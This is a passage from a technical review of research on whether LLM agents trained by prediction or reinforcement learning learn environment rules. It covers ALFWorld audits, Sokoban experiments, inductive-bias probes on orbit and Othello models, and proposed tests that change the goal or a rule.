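| Steps spent repeating a cycle of observations and actions | 24.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
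| Steps whose reasoning weighs several actions | 7.7% | 12.3% | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Tokens written per step | 113 | 122 | 132 | 150 |

Practice with the format probably explains much of the improvement. Episodes were limited to 30 steps, and the base model wasted nearly two-thirds of its steps on answers the game couldn't read or commands it couldn't carry out. All three kinds of training cut this waste by more than two-thirds. An agent that gets more commands executed has more chances to find the object it needs, even if it has learned nothing new about kitchens.

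Less looping would help in the same way, particularly over many attempts. An agent that repeats the same two commands until time runs out will fail every time, while one that keeps trying different commands may succeed occasionally. Less looping would therefore raise pass@64 more than pass@1, as the coin-flip reward did.

The evidence that the agents considered more actions is weaker. A language model labelled 300 steps for each version, so the rise from 7.7% to 12.7% has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. All of these changes are also only correlated with the gain. No experiment, for example, kept the agents looping as often as before to see how much of the gain would disappear.

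The researchers compared the agents' predictions with their actions at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld episodes. The agent with true targets favoured the true observation over a mismatched one by 9.19 more units of log-probability than the agent with mismatched targets did, a factor of nearly 10,000 in the odds. Yet after writing out their reasoning, these two agents and the agent with the coin-flip reward chose similar actions, which differed from the base model's.

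It is less obvious why random rewards should improve an agent's behaviour. When coin flips set the rewards for a group of eight predictions, the chance that all eight rewards are the same is only 0.8%, so almost every group changes the model's weights. A correct prediction is no more likely to earn a 1 than a wrong one. But each run makes hundreds of these chance updates, and they can strengthen useful behaviour that the model already produces some of the time.

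Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this idea on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from soon after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs per set. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and the later one's by 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, the difference between them must depend on what each could already do.

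In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. If the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the prompt brings out relevant behaviour, which random updates can then strengthen by chance. They call the improvement a model can attain this way its "reachability".

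This may explain the results in ALFWorld, where the prompts are full of ordinary household text and the base model already predicted almost half of the replies correctly. But the arithmetic tasks involved no actions or environment, and the results with random rewards varied widely. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80% and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Given this variation, the single coin-flip runs by Che and colleagues don't show how much a typical run would improve.

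An earlier result also seems to conflict with the audit. In the RWML experiments, rewarding an agent only for the form of its answers raised its success in ALFWorld by just 2 points, although a coin flip contains even less information. This is possibly because a format reward has no effect once all eight answers have the right form, since their advantages are then zero, whereas coin flips keep changing the weights until training ends. If so, the explanation includes the continued updates as well as format practice.

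Che and colleagues also tried the coin-flip reward on VisualWebArena, where an agent works from screenshots of websites. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 39.8% of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 34.8% before. That is 10 more tasks (their 95% interval is 1 to 19), which they report as a 14.3% improvement relative to the base model. Pass@1 rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, so the effect was much smaller than in ALFWorld.

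### Evidence that correct predictions help

True targets did have an advantage in ALFWorld when the prompt listed the commands. Pass@1 was 2.75 points higher with true targets than with mismatched targets, and 6.9 points higher than with the coin flip. The advantage over mismatched targets disappeared by eight attempts. Che and colleagues conclude that correct content mainly makes an agent more reliable on a single attempt, which is what matters to someone who uses an agent once.

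The smaller of these differences could easily be chance. Over three runs of the original RWML method, task success varied by ±2.1 points. If that is a standard deviation and every version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 6.9-point advantage over the coin flip is less likely to be chance.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, which introduced SPA, attributes a separate gain to prediction. The researchers compared Sokoban agents whose reasoning contained a plan, a prediction of the next state, or both. They left out the added coordinates and then trained each agent with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

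| Contents of the reasoning | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| Prediction only | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Plan and prediction | 36.3% | 40.6% |

The agent with only a plan was the ordinary reward-trained agent, which skipped the fine-tuning stage that the other two agents went through. The gain of 10.7 points from the first row to the last therefore combines the effects of prediction and fine-tuning.

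Another SPA experiment is closer to the mismatched-target control. The researchers fine-tuned a model on its own beliefs about the current and next states, which were often wrong, instead of the true states. Unlike in the audit, the false content hurt performance. After reinforcement learning with coordinates, this agent solved 39.2% of puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 52.7% for an agent without fine-tuning and 59.8% for one fine-tuned on the true states.

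Differences between the environments may explain the different results. SPA measured how hard each environment's text was for a model to predict. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token, was about 164 for Sokoban boards and 6 for ALFWorld. A model that already knows a lot about ALFWorld's kitchens may need only practice to use that knowledge, but it knows little about Sokoban boards, so accurate examples should matter more there. This explanation would also fit the findings of Mao and colleagues, but nobody has tested it by running the same controls in both environments. Each SPA result comes from a single run of a small model.

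Even in Sokoban, task success kept rising after prediction accuracy had levelled off. During SPA's reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the agent's own predictions rose from 31.9% to 44.4% in the first 100 steps and then plateaued at around 47%. The early gains in prediction may have helped, but something else must have produced the later gains in success.

The audit also tested only Qwen2.5 agents with about 7 billion parameters, so its findings may not apply to other models. A larger model that routinely works through the consequences of several actions might benefit more from accurate predictions. Che and colleagues themselves cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

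#### Changing the predictor and keeping the agent fixed

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether better predictions can cause better actions. At each step, an ALFWorld agent with fixed weights proposed four actions, and a separate model predicted the environment's reply to each. A critic, a network trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, scored the predicted situations, and the agent took the action with the highest score. The experiment varied only the source of the predictions.

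| How the action was chosen | Task success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the environment's real replies | 70.4% |

The agent succeeded more often as the predictions improved. The agent and the critic stayed the same, so practice and formatting can't explain the increase. The 4.7-point difference between the untrained and trained predictors is uncertain on 274 games, since the standard error of the gain over majority voting was 2.5 points. But the trend across all four rows is good evidence that accurate predictions can improve actions.

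Better predictions led to better actions here because the procedure used them to compare the options. It obtained a prediction for every proposed action, rated how useful each predicted outcome was, and chose an action based on those ratings. An agent that has only learned to answer prediction questions may not do any of this. If it never considers what will happen when it cleans the cloth or puts it in the fridge, being able to predict both outcomes won't change which action it chooses.

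The agent could also learn from such comparisons. After the researchers trained it for one pass on the choices that the predictor and critic preferred, its success rate without either of them rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on majority votes instead left it at 56.9%. Predictions can therefore improve an agent during training, though the agent may have learned only which actions to prefer, not what those actions cause.

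### Agents that don't use the predictions they have

Agents that have to decide for themselves how to use predictions often gain nothing from them. Qian and colleagues offered nine models an exact copy of the environment as a tool in four interactive tasks. On average over the tasks, six models did worse with the tool than without it, one did equally well, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by 1 and 2 points.

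Infrequent use of the tool explains only part of this. GPT-5 used it in about 21% of the interactive tasks, and its largest gain was in FrozenLake, from 77% to 89%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99% of the tasks, yet its average success fell from 35% to 27%.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the agents' failures. In the interactive tasks, agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the result of a simulation. In visual question answering, where a video generator replaced the exact copy, they tended to check a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Gao and colleagues' procedure left none of these decisions to the agent, which may be why its less accurate predictions helped when Qian and colleagues' perfect ones did not.

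Agents that made more simulation calls succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, because agents probably simulate more when a task is difficult. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulators better.

An agent can even act against a belief it has just written down. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it should lift another cup. Before each action, the agent writes which answers it still considers possible. If it writes "cups 2, 4" and then answers "cup 4", it is guessing, even though its stated belief is correct.

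The researchers tested three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of visual tasks. They looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own statement still named several possible answers. Before training, the agents gave a final answer anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the tasks. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

The training used the simulator to determine which answers the evidence still allowed. It rewarded agents for gathering more evidence while several answers remained possible and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. It heavily penalized guesses, even correct ones. Average accuracy rose from 25.6% to 42.7% because the agents answered later, with more evidence. Their statements of what was possible did not become consistently more accurate.

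Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the accuracy of the stated beliefs, which resembles prediction training. They compared two similar runs of Qwen3-VL-4B. Both rewarded good decisions about when to answer, and one also rewarded accurate beliefs. The added reward changed the results as follows.

| Tasks | Accurate belief statements, without and with the belief reward | Task accuracy, without and with the belief reward |
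|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames, new games of the kinds used in training | 39% → 57% | 35.3% → 35.9% |
| Pro-Worlds, unfamiliar visual puzzles | 60% → 82% | 23.9% → 21.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the agent's beliefs and not its decisions, the beliefs became much more accurate, but task accuracy on HiddenGames was 24.6%, almost the same as the 24.5% of the untrained model that also wrote down its beliefs. The experiment doesn't directly test prediction training, because these beliefs are about what is currently true, not what an action will cause. But like the audit, it shows that training can make an agent's statements about its environment more accurate without making it act better.

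## Does accurate prediction show that the agent learned the rule?

An agent can predict an environment's replies accurately without learning the rule that produces them. Kepler could predict a planet's position because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry couldn't address. Testing only predictions of a planet's next position would not have distinguished the two accounts. Similarly, an agent that has seen thousands of mugs put in microwaves may predict the reply for the next mug from its resemblance to those cases, and go wrong when the situation is new.

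In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish learning the rule from predicting accurately. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues had tested whether a model's outputs were consistent with a known automaton or street map. The newer test examines how a model learns from a small set of new examples. Such a set never settles how to treat other cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and researchers call its tendency to extrapolate in certain ways its inductive bias. A model that has learned an environment's rule should extrapolate in ways that fit the rule.

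### The inductive-bias probe

For an environment with a limited number of states, the procedure has five steps:

1. The tester picks the states that the model should have learned, such as "microwave open" and "microwave closed".
2. The tester gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collects a small set of action histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on these examples.
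4. The copy labels histories that were not among the examples.
5. The tester repeats this with new random labels and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.

Suppose the history "open" has the label 1. The history "open, close, open" leads to the same state, so a copy that relies on the state should label it 1 too. A copy that relies on the number of commands might label it 0.

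Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = probability that two histories get the same label, if they lead to the same state

D-IB = probability that two histories get different labels, if they lead to different states

A copy that labels everything 1 gets a perfect score on R-IB and zero on D-IB, while one that guesses at random does well only on D-IB. A model therefore needs high scores on both. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

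A planet's state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity) varies continuously, so the researchers adapted the method by comparing the model with an "oracle" trained on the same small datasets but given the true state as input. If the model relies on that state, it should make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle does.

### Planets, a line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted held-out positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning it accounted for more than 99.99% of their variation. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

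In the probe, however, the fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its sun. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple model that had access to the true state.

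They also tested networks on two simpler environments. In the first, an agent on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays. Every network's most probable next move was always legal, but this is weak evidence because "stay" is legal everywhere, so a network could score 100% by always predicting it. The second was Othello, where no move is always legal, and the networks' top choices were still legal more than 99% of the time.

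The table shows the probe's results for two of the five types of network. The "untrained" networks learned the labels from random starting weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
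| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves helped the LSTM a lot on the line task. In Othello, it didn't change the transformer's R-IB, and it made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks' training task partly explained these results. Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, so distinguishing them matters less for predicting moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, and the networks tended to confuse those too.

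Another of their results is more favourable to the networks. They trained the networks on new tasks about the Othello board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. On this task, the transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It had evidently learned something reusable about the board from predicting moves, even though its scores on the probe were mediocre.

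### Whether fine-tuning hides the rule

The most serious objection to the probe is that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment, but used a linear probe to read the force from the model's activations without changing its weights. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed much of the information.

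Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to narrow fine-tuning data. The stars in the original training data varied in mass, but those in the fine-tuning set all had the same mass. Fine-tuning on this set weakened the network's record of speed and distance, which it would need to calculate gravity.

Fine-tuning can also make the original model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the original models predicted poorly, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.21 with the true energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the model learned the new task from scratch.

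Vafa and colleagues had already argued for their approach over linear probes, because a probe may be able to read many different descriptions of the state from the same activations and can't show which of them the model uses. A correlation of 0.91 also accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force, so the model's version of the law was approximate. The two findings are compatible because the network held approximate information about force but didn't rely on it when it learned a new task from a few examples. That lack of reliance may matter more to a developer who plans to retrain an agent.

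The inductive-bias probe's scores also depend on its settings. With 10 examples in each set instead of 100, the Othello transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe is therefore better for comparing models under identical settings than for deciding whether a single model has learned a rule.

A different objection is that the orbit model failed because of how its designers represented space. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so two neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added some noise to make the predictions stable.

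What these models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a model's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the activations encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model given 100 positions made more accurate predictions, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have selected the one that encoded Kepler's ellipse better than the force in Newton's law.

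### What carries over to an LLM agent

The networks in these experiments started from random weights and were trained to predict the next item in one narrow kind of sequence. They chose no actions and received no reward. An LLM agent has been pretrained on a great deal of text about how the world works, and policy RL doesn't train it to predict the environment's replies. The results therefore can't show that reward-trained agents fail to learn rules.

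They bear more directly on prediction training. For example, Li and colleagues trained an ALFWorld simulator that scored nearly perfectly, but that score doesn't show what the simulator would do when a rule applies in an unfamiliar way.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were given 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, this is weak evidence about current LLMs, because the models weren't told that the numbers were forces and are now old.

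Agents trained on reward may well group states the way the networks did. A network trained to predict moves tended to merge boards that allowed the same moves, so an agent trained on reward might merge situations that call for the same action, such as a dirty cloth and a dirty mug that both need to go to the sink. A tester could run the inductive-bias probe on an agent before and after policy RL, and calculate D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same best action and pairs with different best actions. If the gap between the two scores widens after RL, reward training has taught the agent to ignore differences that don't affect its choices.

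### New goals and changed rules

A tester can also look for evidence of the rule in the agent's behaviour, without fine-tuning, by changing only the goal or only one of the environment's rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a similar design. An agent explores an unfamiliar grid world before it learns what the test will be. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the world starts to behave differently, or plan a route to a goal it has just been given.

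Suppose a text household has a red box that heats whatever the agent puts in it, a green box that cools things, and a lamp that also heats them but takes a few steps longer. The training task is always to put a hot potato on the table, and the reward is 1 whether the agent heats the potato with the red box or the lamp. Early in training, the agent tries all three appliances and reads the results, but by the end it always uses the red box.

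The tester then runs two tests, each with one change. In the first, the goal is a cold potato. In the second, the goal is still a hot potato, but the red box now cools things, and the agent finds this out when its first potato comes out cold.

| | New goal: a cold potato | Changed rule: the red box now cools |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward fitting** | Uses the red box out of habit, or picks an appliance at random | Tries the red box again, or picks another appliance at random |
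| **Internalised dynamics** | Goes straight to the green box | Goes to the lamp, and predicts that a mug would also come out of the red box cold |

Only the agent's first choice after each change is informative, because every later reply tells the agent something new. Guesses will sometimes be right, so the tester needs many households. In the changed-rule test, an agent that gives up on the red box and picks one of the other two at random will choose the lamp about half the time. Choosing the lamp in 45 of 60 households (75%) would be nearly four standard errors above chance.

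A failure is harder to interpret than a success. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) lists reasons agents fail, including misreading instructions, giving commands the environment can't interpret, and ending the task too early. An agent might know that the green box cools things and still fail for one of these reasons. Asking it to predict what each appliance will do, in the same households, would help show whether it lacks the knowledge or uses it poorly.

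*Logic-RL* (2025), which studied a model trained by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, offers a way to put a number on this kind of failure. Its memorisation score is

accuracy on familiar problems × (1 − share of those solved that the model still solves after a small change)

An agent that succeeds in 95% of familiar households, and in 40% of those after the change, would score 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The measure is valid only if the altered problem is no harder than the original. The lamp takes more steps than the red box, so the tester would have to compensate, for example by extending the step limit.

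### Predicting several steps ahead

The tester can also give the agent a list of commands and ask for the final state, without showing the replies in between. An agent that predicts single steps correctly 98% of the time should be right about 82% of the time after ten steps, if its errors are independent and it never recovers from one. A much lower score would suggest that it knows what individual commands do but can't use the result of one to work out the result of the next.

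The choice of sequences matters more than their length. If a mug goes into the red box and then the green one, it ends up cold, but in the opposite order it ends up hot. An agent that considers only which appliances were used will give the same answer for both. An agent that considers only the last appliance will get both right, so the sequences should also include commands whose effect depends on something much earlier, such as closing the red box at the start. Vafa and colleagues took a similar precaution in Othello by using openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders, so a network couldn't recognise a board just from which moves had been played.

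The tester should grade the predicted state rather than the exact wording. The simulator that Li and colleagues trained on TextWorld reproduced the game's exact reply in 70.6% of steps, but this understates its accuracy because the game can describe the same state in several ways.

### Keeping pretraining out of the test

The household example is flawed because red suggests heat, so an LLM might guess what the red box does without training. As with the planted simulator mistakes, the tester can train a second copy of the agent under the opposite rules, where the red box cools and the green box heats. The tester can then check whether each copy goes to the right box for its own household.

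Invented rules are useful in tests because prior knowledge can make an agent look as if it understands an environment. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent that relied on prior knowledge did reasonably well where the environment mostly matched that knowledge, but scored close to zero on two sets of puzzles where a hidden rule contradicted it. In one episode, the agent unlocked a door on its fifteenth step, saw that it was unlocked but still closed, and spent all its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

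Renaming familiar objects also makes pretraining less helpful, but it can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that new layouts or characters can slow an agent's learning even when the rules stay the same. If testers change names and rules together, they won't know which change caused a drop in performance. Testing a third version of the household, with new names but the usual rules, would show how much of the drop comes from the names alone.

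*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar an environment's text is, but perplexity can't replace such a control. A sentence saying that a fridge heats soup is ordinary English, so its words may be easy for a model to predict even though the rule is strange.

### Changed-rule tests after reinforcement learning

The best-known test of this kind is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model imitates correct answers. One of its tasks was a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a king, a 5, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the new rule but 21 under the old one.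 Reinforcement learning improved performance under both rules, while SFT made performance under the new rule worse. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not just teach the model to repeat the old answers. But the prompt stated the rule, so the model only had to read the new rule and apply it. In the household test, the agent instead has to remember what the appliances do and work out what has changed. The reinforcement learning also started from a model that had been through some SFT, which the researchers found necessary to stabilise its output format.

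Later work disputes the general claim that SFT only memorises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's poor generalisation to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can answer correctly without using that instruction. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that SFT also generalises when its training data sufficiently cover the methods that the new problems require.

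The difference may still be real for some kinds of knowledge. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), models learned to find paths through a network of points. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning memorised which points tended to appear together, while those trained by reinforcement learning better captured which points were directly connected. These connections are the environment's dynamics, so in this case the models trained by reinforcement learning learned part of the rule.

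Agents trained by imitation can also keep using the action names they learned after those names change. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) changed the ALFWorld command "go to" to "navigate to". The trained agents kept issuing the old command, even after repeated replies that it was invalid, whereas untrained models almost never did. The trained agents may still have known what moving to a desk does and written "go to" out of habit. The result doesn't show whether agents trained on reward have the same problem.

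*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* tested agents trained first on prediction and then on reward. After training on Sokoban puzzles with a 6-by-6 board and one box, an agent solved 0.9% of 10-by-10 puzzles with two boxes on a single attempt. An agent trained directly on the larger puzzles solved 0.1%. The rules for pushing boxes are the same on both boards, so the low score could mean that the first agent hadn't learned them, or that it couldn't plan far enough ahead. Asking it to predict the results of single moves on the larger board would help distinguish between these explanations.

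The same Sokoban agent solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, no better than the untrained model, which solved 17.2%. But FrozenLake has different rules, so even a perfect understanding of Sokoban might not have helped.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) comes closest to the household test. Its agent plays text puzzles in which obstacles block the exit, such as a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The researchers wrote the pretraining text themselves, so they controlled what the agent already knew. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing, but the rule may have changed. A single failure with the key is therefore ambiguous. If the key never works after a change, an ideal agent that starts with a belief ν that the rule has changed should believe it, after k failures, with probability

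π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k]

The hammer becomes the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. If the agent starts at 10%, for example, the probability rises to 36% after one failure and 74% after two, so the agent should try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

Whether reinforcement learning taught the agent to use the new tool depended on how often the agent already tried it before training. The researchers could predict the outcome in advance by using the base model to estimate how many groups of attempts would include at least one success with the new tool. If an agent tries the hammer in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will include such an attempt. When the key no longer works, every attempt in the remaining groups fails, and under GRPO the agent learns nothing from those groups.

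An agent that keeps using the key after such training may do so because it never saw the hammer succeed. One that switches after two failures may have learned that the rule can change, or it may have learned only to switch tools after two failures. To tell these apart, a tester could change a kind of rule that never changed in training, such as which door leads out of the room, and ask the agent, before it acts, what it expects to happen.
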